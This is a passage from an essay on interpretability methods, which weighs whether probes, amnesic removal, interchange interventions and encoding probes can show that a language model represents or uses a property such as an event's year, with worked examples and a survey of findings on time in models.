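Suppose editing a model's year activations changes its answer to "When did the Suez crisis happen?" but not the tense of its verbs when it describes the crisis. On Harding's account, the activations represent the year for the question-answering task, and the result for tense doesn't count against this. Yetman would want to know how many other date-related tasks the edit affects. But he accepts that there is no universal threshold for robustness, and points out that we wouldn't judge a man's ability to make friends by testing it on jellyfish. Under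 either account, researchers must specify the tasks before claiming that a model doesn't represent the year.

### Content from causal role

Neither set of criteria explains why a state has one content rather than another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) suggests that at least some internal states get their content from their role in an algorithm the system carries out.

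Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and judges whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and then checks whether those two results agree. The second result means "the faces match" because it depends on the faces and feeds into the final comparison in the right way.

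A network carries out this algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm:

τ(result of running the network after intervention i) = result of running the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions. If the equation holds, the network's states inherit the content of the algorithm's variables. For networks trained on this task, the translation must first rotate the activation space, because no grouping of individual neurons was found to match the variables.

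Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that takes a shortcut. Its first variable records whether the shapes match, but its second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output just copies the second variable. The table shows what happens when the shapes match and the faces don't:

| | First variable | Second variable | Output | Output after changing the first variable to "no" |
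|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three comparisons | Shapes match: yes | Faces match: no | No | Yes |
| Shortcut | Shapes match: yes | Final answer: no | No | No |

The two circuits give the same output for every input, and a probe for matching shapes would be perfectly accurate on both. But only the first circuit uses the variable that the probe reads. The shortcut circuit has no variable for whether the faces match. Whether they match depends on whether its two variables agree, so a linear probe on those variables would fail for the same reason as in the exclusive-or example.

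However, even the shortcut circuit carries out the three-comparison algorithm if we allow complicated enough translations. The intervention that corresponds to "the shapes don't match" then has to change both the value of the circuit's first variable and how the circuit computes its second. Geiger and colleagues say that the circuit does represent the match in a sense, but that the content is no longer carried simply by a set of possible states. They leave open which translations to allow. A finding that a model doesn't use some information therefore depends on which kinds of intervention researchers allow.

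Their account also makes misrepresentation harder to identify. Suppose a network follows the three-comparison algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or that it follows, without error, a slightly different algorithm with a variable that means "these match, or they are that odd pair". Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if we have reason to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well. The same question arises when a model dates the Suez crisis to 1966, because calling this an error assumes that the model's state is supposed to track the actual year.

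### Further conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a model has something like beliefs. They look for an internal representation of truth, which would mark a sentence as true or false and help determine the output. They propose four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** What researchers read from the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
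- **Coherence.** It respects logic, doesn't depend on wording, and extends to combinations. If it works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it also works for the two sentences joined by "and".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model uses it as one would use a belief. For instance, a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain should stop doing so if researchers edit its activations to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false.

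They don't list misrepresentation, because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value.

In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy. The original datasets contained no negated statements, and when they added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. This suggests that the probes had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. The model may still have a representation of truth that the probes missed.

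### What it means to fail each criterion

The criteria differ in what counts as a failure and in how much a failure can show:

| Criterion | Negative result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No suitable probe beats the baseline, and the search had high power | The state examined probably doesn't represent the property, but another layer or token might |
| Use | Removing the information doesn't change the output as predicted | The state carries the information without representing the property, at least for this task |
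| Misrepresentation | Correcting the state doesn't fix the model's errors | Those errors have another cause, but the state might still be wrong in other cases |
| Robust behavior | The state affects one task but not related ones | Any claim of representation should be limited to that task |
| Coherence | The reading changes with negation or rewording | This way of reading the model doesn't track truth |
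| Uniformity | Each subject needs its own probe | The model has no single representation of truth that known methods can read, but may track truth piecemeal |

Failing a criterion rules out representation only if the criterion is necessary. Yetman presents his conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, though she thinks researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. So neither account strictly implies premise 4. We could make the premise true by definition, but that would be a choice about how to use the word "represented".

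A probe directly tests only the information criterion. Yetman compares a small probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may also succeed where the child fails. He therefore considers one probe's failure poor evidence that the information is absent. If every probe researchers try fails, he considers that strong but defeasible evidence of absence, and thinks the network is probably relying on something like a look-up table.

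Several failed probes are strong evidence only if the probes are of different kinds. Even then, it is doubtful that the failures show the model is using a look-up table. If a model looked up the date of the Suez crisis in a stored table, its activations would have to contain the year, or the token it was about to write, once it had found the entry, so a probe at that point should succeed.

### Handling a notion without representing it

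The simplest candidate counterexample to premise 5 is a look-up table. It lists inputs with their outputs, so a system that uses one retrieves an answer instead of working it out.

Yetman's main argument against look-up tables is that they can't deal with new inputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. But language models sometimes succeed on inputs they can't have memorized. One of his examples is Othello-GPT, which made legal moves in games that began with a move missing from its training data.

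His other example is a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a GPT model 60 examples of numerical color codes with their names, all from one part of the color spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The correct name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they paired codes and names at random. They then changed all the codes in a way that preserved the relations between the colors. The new pairs were unlikely to appear in the training data, but the model still scored 36 percent. Yetman concludes that it had probably learned the structure of the color space.

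A defender of the view that models use look-up tables could reply that the tables are approximate and group similar inputs together. Yetman imagines a translator that has never seen "kitty" but translates it as *chaton*, French for "kitten", because the two English words share pairs of letters. Yetman answers that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input. This is a good reply if the question is whether the translator represents anything at all, but the translator represents pairs of letters rather than kittens. Similarly, a model might date events by grouping them according to words such as "steam" or "satellite", and so represent features of the wording but not time.

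Yetman doesn't claim that models never use look-up tables, and he denies that flexible behavior proves that a system has representations. In his example, Maha has to pick up her children from school on an unfamiliar route. She could get there by using a map, but also by trying every road or always turning right. She could also have a good map and still fail to get there because of roadworks.

#### Several partial mechanisms

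A model might also combine several mechanisms, none of which covers the whole concept. Yetman discusses a finding that BERT tended to label one sentence as following from another if the other contained all its words. This rule does well on common test sets, but by this rule "The king defeated the general" would wrongly follow from "The king was defeated by the general". A model with several such rules could behave fairly well without any state that stands for logical consequence.

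Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something similar with truth. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues more generally that we should allow for networks with several kinds of representation, in several formats.

Piecemeal storage can easily make a probe fail. Suppose one activation increases with the year for battles and decreases with the year for albums, and the two sets of dates have the same mean and spread. A linear probe trained only on battles would predict the year perfectly, as would one trained only on albums. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of both could do no better than guessing the mean year, even if other activations distinguished battles from albums.

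#### Dispositions in the weights

A model may conform to a rule without having any state that represents it. Yetman distinguishes conforming to a rule from acting because one represents it. Suppose Maha turns right whenever she is lost, but only because she finds right turns more comfortable. She conforms to a rule she doesn't represent. A model's weights might similarly lead it to use the past tense after "yesterday" and to describe causes before their effects, without any activation that stands for the direction of time.

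Probes are badly suited to finding such dispositions because a probe needs a property that varies between examples, such as the year. If a model treats time as running in one direction in every text, there are no contrasting examples to train the probe on. The disposition would show up in the model's behavior across many texts and in the weights that produce it.

### What having a concept demands

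Whether any of these arrangements would amount to having a concept depends on what concepts are. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought that he called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that the Suez crisis was brief, and who has the ideas of the Moon landing and of being expensive, can also think that the Moon landing was brief and that the Suez crisis was expensive. A person who could apply "brief" only to the Suez crisis wouldn't have the concept of brevity.

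For time, this means a model with the concept "before" should be able to apply it to any events it can describe, including fictional and future ones. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a representation extend to combinations of sentences is similar, but it concerns how researchers read a model's beliefs rather than what the model can think. A successful year probe doesn't show that a model meets Evans's condition, because the model's year activations might work only for famous events and have no effect on how it handles the order of events in a story.

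Inferential-role views hold that having a concept consists in making the right inferences with it. Someone who has the concept "before" can infer from "A came before B" and "B came before C" that A came before C, and rejects the claim that C came before A. Harding notes that some researchers find a closely related theory, conceptual role semantics, a natural account of meaning in language models because it derives a representation's content from its role within the system. Critics doubt that internal roles are enough to connect a state to the world. Even if a model made all the right inferences with "1956", it could remain unclear whether the model uses "1956" to refer to a year or only follows patterns in how people write about years. Neither a successful probe nor a failed one can settle that question.

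One hypothetical model has a clear direction for the year of historical events and can state their dates, but it guesses when asked which of two events came first. In a second hypothetical model, no probe finds the year, but the model can order the events of a story it has just read, infer the order of two events from their relation to a third, and judge which event lasted longer. A year probe would give more evidence of representation in the first model, but the second better satisfies both Evans's condition and inferential-role views.

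The second model's success doesn't settle premise 5 either. Someone who thinks having a concept just is having abilities like these can say the model has the concept, whatever its activations contain. But those who think concepts are internal representations from which thoughts are built won't accept good performance alone as proof, and will want to know how the model achieves it.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, and that decision theorists derive people's beliefs from their preferences. They still look inside models because a model's behavior offers less evidence than a person's, and they think it probably wouldn't be useful to attribute beliefs to a model that had no suitable representation. This is a reason to search a model's activations, but not to conclude that having beliefs requires such a representation. The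 reason is also weaker than it was in 2024, because models now carry out long tasks with tools, which provides much more behavior to interpret.

Even if concepts are only abilities, a model's activations must differ between cases it correctly answers differently. If the second model says "yes" when A came before B and "no" when B came before A, its activations must differ by the time it answers, and a probe at that point should be able to predict the answer. But the probe might find only a state that means "yes", which isn't a representation of time because the model would also use it for questions about color or arithmetic.

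## How interventions test whether information is used

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information during a run or replacing it with information from another run.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. Their method needs a trained model, a task to measure it on, and words labeled with the property. It starts with an ordinary linear probe. For each direction w that the probe reads, the researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

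new h = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

They then train another probe on the changed activations, remove its directions too, and repeat this until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Finally, they pass the changed activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Elazar and colleagues changed BERT's final activations, so the only part of the model left to run was the part that turns those activations into a word.

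Any change to the activations might lower the model's accuracy, so the method has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Linear probe | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | After random removal | After removing the property |
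|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to parent word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The results for 12-class part of speech clearly show that word prediction depended on linear information about part of speech in the final activations. Removing that information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did, and giving the model the part-of-speech labels back raised accuracy to 97.3 percent.

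Linear probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm, so BERT's word-prediction layer apparently doesn't depend on them. This doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may process them in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7 to 56.9 percent without phrase starts and to 56.2 percent without phrase ends, slightly more than after random removal.

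#### More precise removal

The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 directions, and BERT has only 768 activations per token, so removing random directions was unsurprisingly almost as destructive. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8 percent, so the procedure had also removed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activations for that class and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes only as many directions as there are classes, and its inventors proved that it removes all linear information about the property. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 percent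 before any removal:

| What the researchers removed | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by repeated probes | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as for LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

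With repeated probes, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses either property. LEACE gives a positive result for both, so the earlier null result came from the method's imprecision. The effects also look much smaller with LEACE. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 85 with repeated probes.

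An average can also hide a large effect on one class. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke down the results for the 12 part-of-speech labels by class, LEACE had lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 percentage points, from 88 percent, and had no effect on verbs. If determiners had been rare in the test set, the average might have shown no effect.

### Exchanging activations between two runs

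Removing a property shows that the output depends on it, but not how the model uses it. An interchange intervention can test a more specific hypothesis. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) start with a network, an algorithm it might be carrying out, and a guess about where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations at one location from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Then they make the same exchange with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

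Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. The input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. If we replace its stored sum with the one computed for the input (4, 5, 6), the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is correct.

Now consider two networks that both add correctly. The separate network has one activation for x + y and another for z, and outputs their sum. The decoy network, which Geiger and colleagues constructed to show the limits of probing, has three activations:

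h₁ = x + y  h₂ = x + y + z  h₃ = z

Its output is simply h₂. A probe can read x + y perfectly from h₁ in both networks. The exchange distinguishes them:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network, (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Separate network, h₁ from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 3 | – | 12 |
| Decoy network, (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Decoy network, h₁ from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

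In the decoy network, h₁ has no effect on the output.

Researchers usually summarize many such exchanges as interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs for which the network's output after the exchange matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested)

A perfect match gives an IIA of 1, but a location the network doesn't use won't necessarily give 0. Suppose the task has only a few possible answers, and for 70 percent of pairs the algorithm gives the same answer with or without the exchange. A network that performs the task perfectly without using the chosen location will then have an IIA of 0.7. Geiger and colleagues call the remaining pairs, for which the exchange should change the answer, "impactful". A null result is much easier to interpret if researchers report IIA for these pairs separately.

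A high IIA on impactful pairs shows that the location contains the variable and that the network uses it as the algorithm does, at least for the inputs tested. A low IIA could mean that the network follows a different algorithm, stores the variable elsewhere, or stores it at the chosen location mixed with other variables.

### Learning what to exchange

A third network shows how mixing can cause a false negative. It has two activations, a and b, and each contains some of both quantities:

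a = 0.6 (x + y) − 0.8 z  b = 0.8 (x + y) + 0.6 z

The network's output is −0.2a + 1.4b, which equals x + y + z. For the input (1, 2, 3), a is −0.6 and b is 4.2. For (4, 5, 6), a is 0.6 and b is 10.8. Replacing a in the first run with its value from the second gives an output of 5.76. Replacing b instead gives 15.24, and replacing both gives 15. Replacing only x + y would give 9 + 3 = 12. None of the three outputs is 12, so a researcher who replaced only whole activations would conclude that the network doesn't use x + y.

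But the two activations are a rotated version of x + y and z. Rotating them back gives (3, 3) for the first input and (9, 6) for the second. If we take x + y = 9 from the second input, keep z = 3 from the first, and rotate forward, a becomes 3 and b becomes 9. The output is −0.6 + 12.6 = 12, as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples. The setup is the same as for an ordinary interchange intervention, except that researchers choose a layer and how many dimensions to exchange instead of choosing the exact activations. For each training pair, the procedure rotates both lists of activations, exchanges the chosen coordinates, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers can then measure IIA on new pairs.

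A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that some subspace of the layer plays the role of the variable, but a low IIA shows only that training didn't find one. As with a failed probe, training may have gone badly, or the variable may not have the linear form that a rotation can isolate.

### Predicting activations from properties

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoding probe, which predicts a model's activations from known properties of the input, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the properties from the activations. The encoding probe measures how much of the activations a property accounts for, but it isn't an intervention and can't show whether the model uses the property.

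The input is a set of activations and several groups of features, such as word meanings, grammatical labels and the identity of a speaker. The researchers fit a penalized linear regression that predicts every activation from all the features, and calculate the share of variance it leaves unexplained. They then refit the regression without one group. The increase in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond what the others explain.

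How well probes can decode a feature can differ greatly from how much of the variance in a model's representations it explains. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. Yet leaving out the speech-sound features raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker. Shen and colleagues also tested a version trained to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from its top layers, even though speech-sound features explained almost none of the variance there.

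A null result from an encoding probe is poor evidence that a property isn't encoded. If a model has 768 independent activations with equal variance, and one of them stores the year exactly, the year explains only 1/768 (0.13 percent) of the total variance across the activations. Yet a linear probe would recover the year perfectly, and the model could depend heavily on that activation. A null result may also mean that the other features in the regression already contain the property.

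Encoding probes, which predict activations from a concept, have a clear advantage for negative results. In the earlier example, no probe could predict the year from an activation that stored only an event's distance from 1975. But the year determines the distance, so a flexible encoding probe could predict that activation exactly. Shen and colleagues' linear regression could do this if it received each year as a separate category, but not if it received the year as a single number.

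### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

The decoy network is artificial, but trained networks also contain decodable information that they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* describes an experiment on tense in which researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Others were trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

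Probes for tense did about equally well whether the networks were trained on the past tense alone or on mixed tenses. For the simplest networks, which add up word vectors, accuracy was 82.2 percent after past-tense training and 82.4 percent after mixed training, where guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the information about tense came from the networks' starting word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. With random starting vectors, accuracy on these networks fell to about 61 percent in both cases. A network can therefore inherit information about tense from its starting vectors, whether or not its own task requires it.

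Geiger and colleagues compared probes with interchange interventions on a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence, such as "some baker eats no bread", follows from another. The answer depends partly on how the two sentences' objects are related, for example whether one phrase is more general than the other. Probes could read this relation at nearly every layer and token tested, but exchanging activations between inputs changed the answer as predicted at only a few. A researcher who relied on probes alone would have greatly overestimated how many locations affect the answer.

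#### Thirty-two models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined whether probe scores were related to behavior across 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "donate" and "donates" after a plural subject. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

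None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' overall accuracy on BLiMP. Two of them predicted accuracy on one of the 13 individual grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence, because a control probe trained on a nongrammatical task predicted accuracy on a different phenomenon.

This negative result comes from 32 models, and a study of that size has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.48 or larger. The figures for the best-known of the three probes imply a correlation of 0.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. That rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent models would.

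The results for individual sentences are more persuasive. For four difficult kinds of sentence pair, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe recovered the grammatical link that should matter most, such as the one between subject and verb. For three of these kinds, the probe's success matched the model's on only 40 to 60 percent of pairs for most models.

I don't think Agarwal and colleagues' finding preempts the question of whether models use what probes recover, although they argue that it does. All 32 models might depend on the trees that probes find, and their scores might differ for another reason, such as how neatly each model arranges the information. Only intervening on a model can settle whether it uses the trees. The study does show that a low probe score is a poor reason to predict that a model will make grammatical mistakes.

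### Why an intervention can miss information that a model uses

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* remarks that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one", referring to experiments that suppress a property rather than probes that fail to find one. If a model performs just as well after researchers suppress the property, they can conclude that the model doesn't need it for that task. If performance drops, the property may still be unimportant, because the suppression may have damaged something else.

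This reasoning is sound only if the suppression worked. In the same paper, the researchers tried to suppress a property by training a network against an opponent that tried to detect it, but found that some of it remained. Even when one copy of a property is completely gone, there are at least three ways a model can keep performing well.

#### Duplicate copies

A model may store the same information in two places. Suppose it stores the year 1956 in activations at two tokens and answers with whichever value is larger. If we set either copy to zero, the answer is still 1956. Testing each copy separately would therefore suggest that the model uses neither, but if we set both to zero, the model can no longer answer 1956.

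An exchange would detect part of this. Replacing A's year with 1989 changes the answer to 1989, but replacing it with 1945 leaves the answer unchanged. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about one half might therefore mean that a second copy exists, rather than that the hypothesis is half wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in mice. Before a delayed movement, neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, so silencing only one side would have given a misleading picture of how the mouse prepares to move.

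#### Compensation by later layers

When an intervention damages one part of a model, later parts may compensate. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for removed attention heads. The amount of compensation varied with the input.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and a later head adds 1. If we remove the first head, the later one adds 3 instead of 1, so the total falls only from 4 to 3. If we remove the first head but hold the later one at its original value, the total falls from 4 to 1. The drop of 1 shows how well the model can do without the first head, and the drop of 3 shows how much the model normally relies on it.

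#### Nonlinear traces

LEACE removes all linear information about a property, but a later layer may use nonlinear information. In the earlier exclusive-or example, there is no linear information to remove, so amnesic probing would stop before changing anything. The model's performance would stay the same, even if every answer depended on the property.

A model can use information that a probe fails to find. The small recurrent networks that stored sequences as onions used information that linear probes almost entirely missed. Elazar and colleagues are therefore wrong in general when they write that if a probe does no better than chance, "the information cannot be used by the model, to begin with", though the claim is more defensible for final activations, where little computation remains. A researcher who removes a property should also train nonlinear probes on the changed activations. If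 those probes can still recover the property, an unchanged output is no evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### When the alignment map is too flexible

To handle nonlinear storage, researchers can replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, such as a reversible neural network. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm perfectly.

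Two of these assumptions explain how this can happen. One is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recover the input from the activations and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. The other is that the activations can be changed to produce any possible output. After the exchange, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so the map does the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

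The decoy network shows this on a small scale. It never uses h₁, and its output unit copies h₂, the total. But suppose our map replaces h₂ with h₂ − h₃, which equals x + y. This is 6 − 3 = 3 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 − 6 = 9 for (4, 5, 6). If we replace the 3 with the 9 in the first input's activations and convert back by adding h₃, which is still 3, h₂ becomes 12, as the algorithm predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 1. We could say that the network represents x + y, or that our map computed it by subtraction. A rotation of the three activations can't produce the predicted answer for every pair.

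Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed the menu to", where the right answer is "Anna". Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models with random weights. These maps also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

#### Possible replies

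The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. Sutter and colleagues agree that their general result doesn't apply under this restriction. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, so a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not evidence against the network using a variable that it stores nonlinearly.

Researchers can also consider the complexity of the map. Sutter and colleagues found that as a model trained, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect IIA, so the complexity seems to reflect something the model has learned. They point out that there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Description length, which Voita and Titov used for probes, might offer one because it counts the bits needed to specify the map, but researchers would still have to choose a code for describing maps.

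A third reply is to fit the same family of maps to a network with random weights as a control. If the maps do just as well there, the high IIA is not evidence of anything the network learned. Researchers can also test the map on names and sentence patterns absent from its training data, which should expose a map that works like a look-up table. Neither test proves that the map has found the network's own variables, but together they would rule out the most obvious false positives.

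An IIA of 1 reached with a very flexible map isn't enough to show that a model uses the year. But if researchers allow only rotations, a low IIA supports only the claim that the model doesn't use the year in linear form.

### A strong case that a model doesn't use a property

Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses cues in the names of events, such as "steam" or "satellite", rather than their years to determine which of two events came first. No single test could establish this, but several tests with different weaknesses could make it probable.

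The search for the year should come first. Linear and nonlinear probes should both fail to find it at every layer and token that could affect the answer. The same search should find planted signals and a similar quantity that the model is known to contain. If the probes do find the year, the claim can still be true, but the interventions are then the only evidence for it.

The researcher should next remove any information about the year that the probes can find, at all the relevant tokens at once, so that the model can't use a second copy. Nonlinear probes should fail afterward. The answers should change no more than after removing equally many random directions, even when the researcher holds later components at their original values. The researcher should also examine different kinds of events separately, in case the model uses years only for battles.

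Interchange interventions should fail as well. The researcher can choose pairs of events for which swapping the years should reverse the answer, and use distributed alignment search to look for a subspace where swapping activations does reverse it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on these pairs should be no higher for the subspace it finds than for a random one. The researcher has to choose the family of maps in advance and show that it can succeed by using it to find some other variable that the model relies on for a similar task.

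Finally, the researcher should test the rival explanation. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions that distinguish between competing accounts of what a component does. If the model relies on cues in the names, swapping the information about those cues should reverse its answers, and removing that information should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. This is probably the most valuable test, because a model that orders events correctly must be using some information to do so. If the cues account for nearly all its answers, including its mistakes, the year can explain little more. If most answers are still correct after the cues are removed, the model has another source of information, and the year is again a plausible one.

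## What has been found about time in language models

Researchers who study time in language models have tested for several different things, and a model could have any one of them without the others.

| What researchers test | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | When the Suez crisis happened | Internal, mainly from probes |
| Weekdays and months | Which day comes two days after Saturday | Internal, from probes and interventions |
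| A year given in the prompt | Which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 | Internal, from interventions |
| Tense | Whether "was" or "will" comes next | Behavioral and internal |
| The current year | What year it is now | Behavioral and internal |
| Elapsed time | Which of two replies took longer to write | Behavioral |

Behavioral evidence comes from what a model writes, or from the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Internal evidence comes from reading or changing its activations. Failing to find one item in the table is hardly any evidence about the others. For example, a model with an excellent internal timeline of history may have no way to tell how long a user took to type a question.

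### Dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes from 2023 are influential evidence that language models represent time and geography. Garg compared the probes' published scores on all six datasets with the spelling baseline. The last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the probes closed.

| Dataset | Spelling alone (R²) | Smallest Llama-2 | Largest Llama-2 | Headroom recovered, smallest and largest |
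|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% and 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% and 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% and 54% |

The claim about geography is well supported for the world and for the United States. Names reveal a lot about location, and some of Llama-2's inputs even included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", but the probes recovered most of what spelling doesn't explain.

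The evidence doesn't show whether Llama-2 has a map of New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model scored best there and suggested that larger models may form maps of individual cities. But its score of 0.36 is within the spelling baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Garg points out that larger models might just make better use of borough names and numbers in the strings. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test also supports this explanation, because probes trained without one borough did only slightly better than chance on that borough. Llama-2 could still have a map of the city that these probes missed.

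Probes on the smallest model scored 0.79 on both historical figures and entertainment, but they closed 46 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for the people and 75 percent for the works. Part of this difference may arise because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the data split, so a classifier couldn't learn a creator's typical wording from the training titles and use it on the test titles. Model size mattered most for headlines, where probing only the smallest Llama-2 would have revealed little beyond spelling.

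### Weekdays and months

Unlike years, weekdays and months repeat. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent them as circles. Their interventions on two models indicated that the models use these circles in calendar arithmetic. On a circle, "two days later" is the same rotation from Monday as from Saturday.

A circle can make a linear probe look mediocre even if the model's information is perfect. Suppose two activations store the weekday as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with Monday at angle zero. If we number the days from 1 to 7, the best linear probe is

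predicted day = 4 − 1.00 × (horizontal coordinate) − 2.08 × (vertical coordinate)

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle and numbered from Monday to Sunday, the best linear probe for the day's number has an R² of 0.66 and places Monday after Wednesday. It fits poorly because Sunday and Monday are neighbors on the circle but have the numbers farthest apart. For twelve months on a circle, the best R² would be 0.63. A researcher who expected a straight line might conclude from these R² values that the model represents the calendar only roughly. Yet a linear classifier that gives each day its own score would be right every time, because each day's point lies farther in its own direction than any other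 point does.

### Linear dates and temporal reasoning

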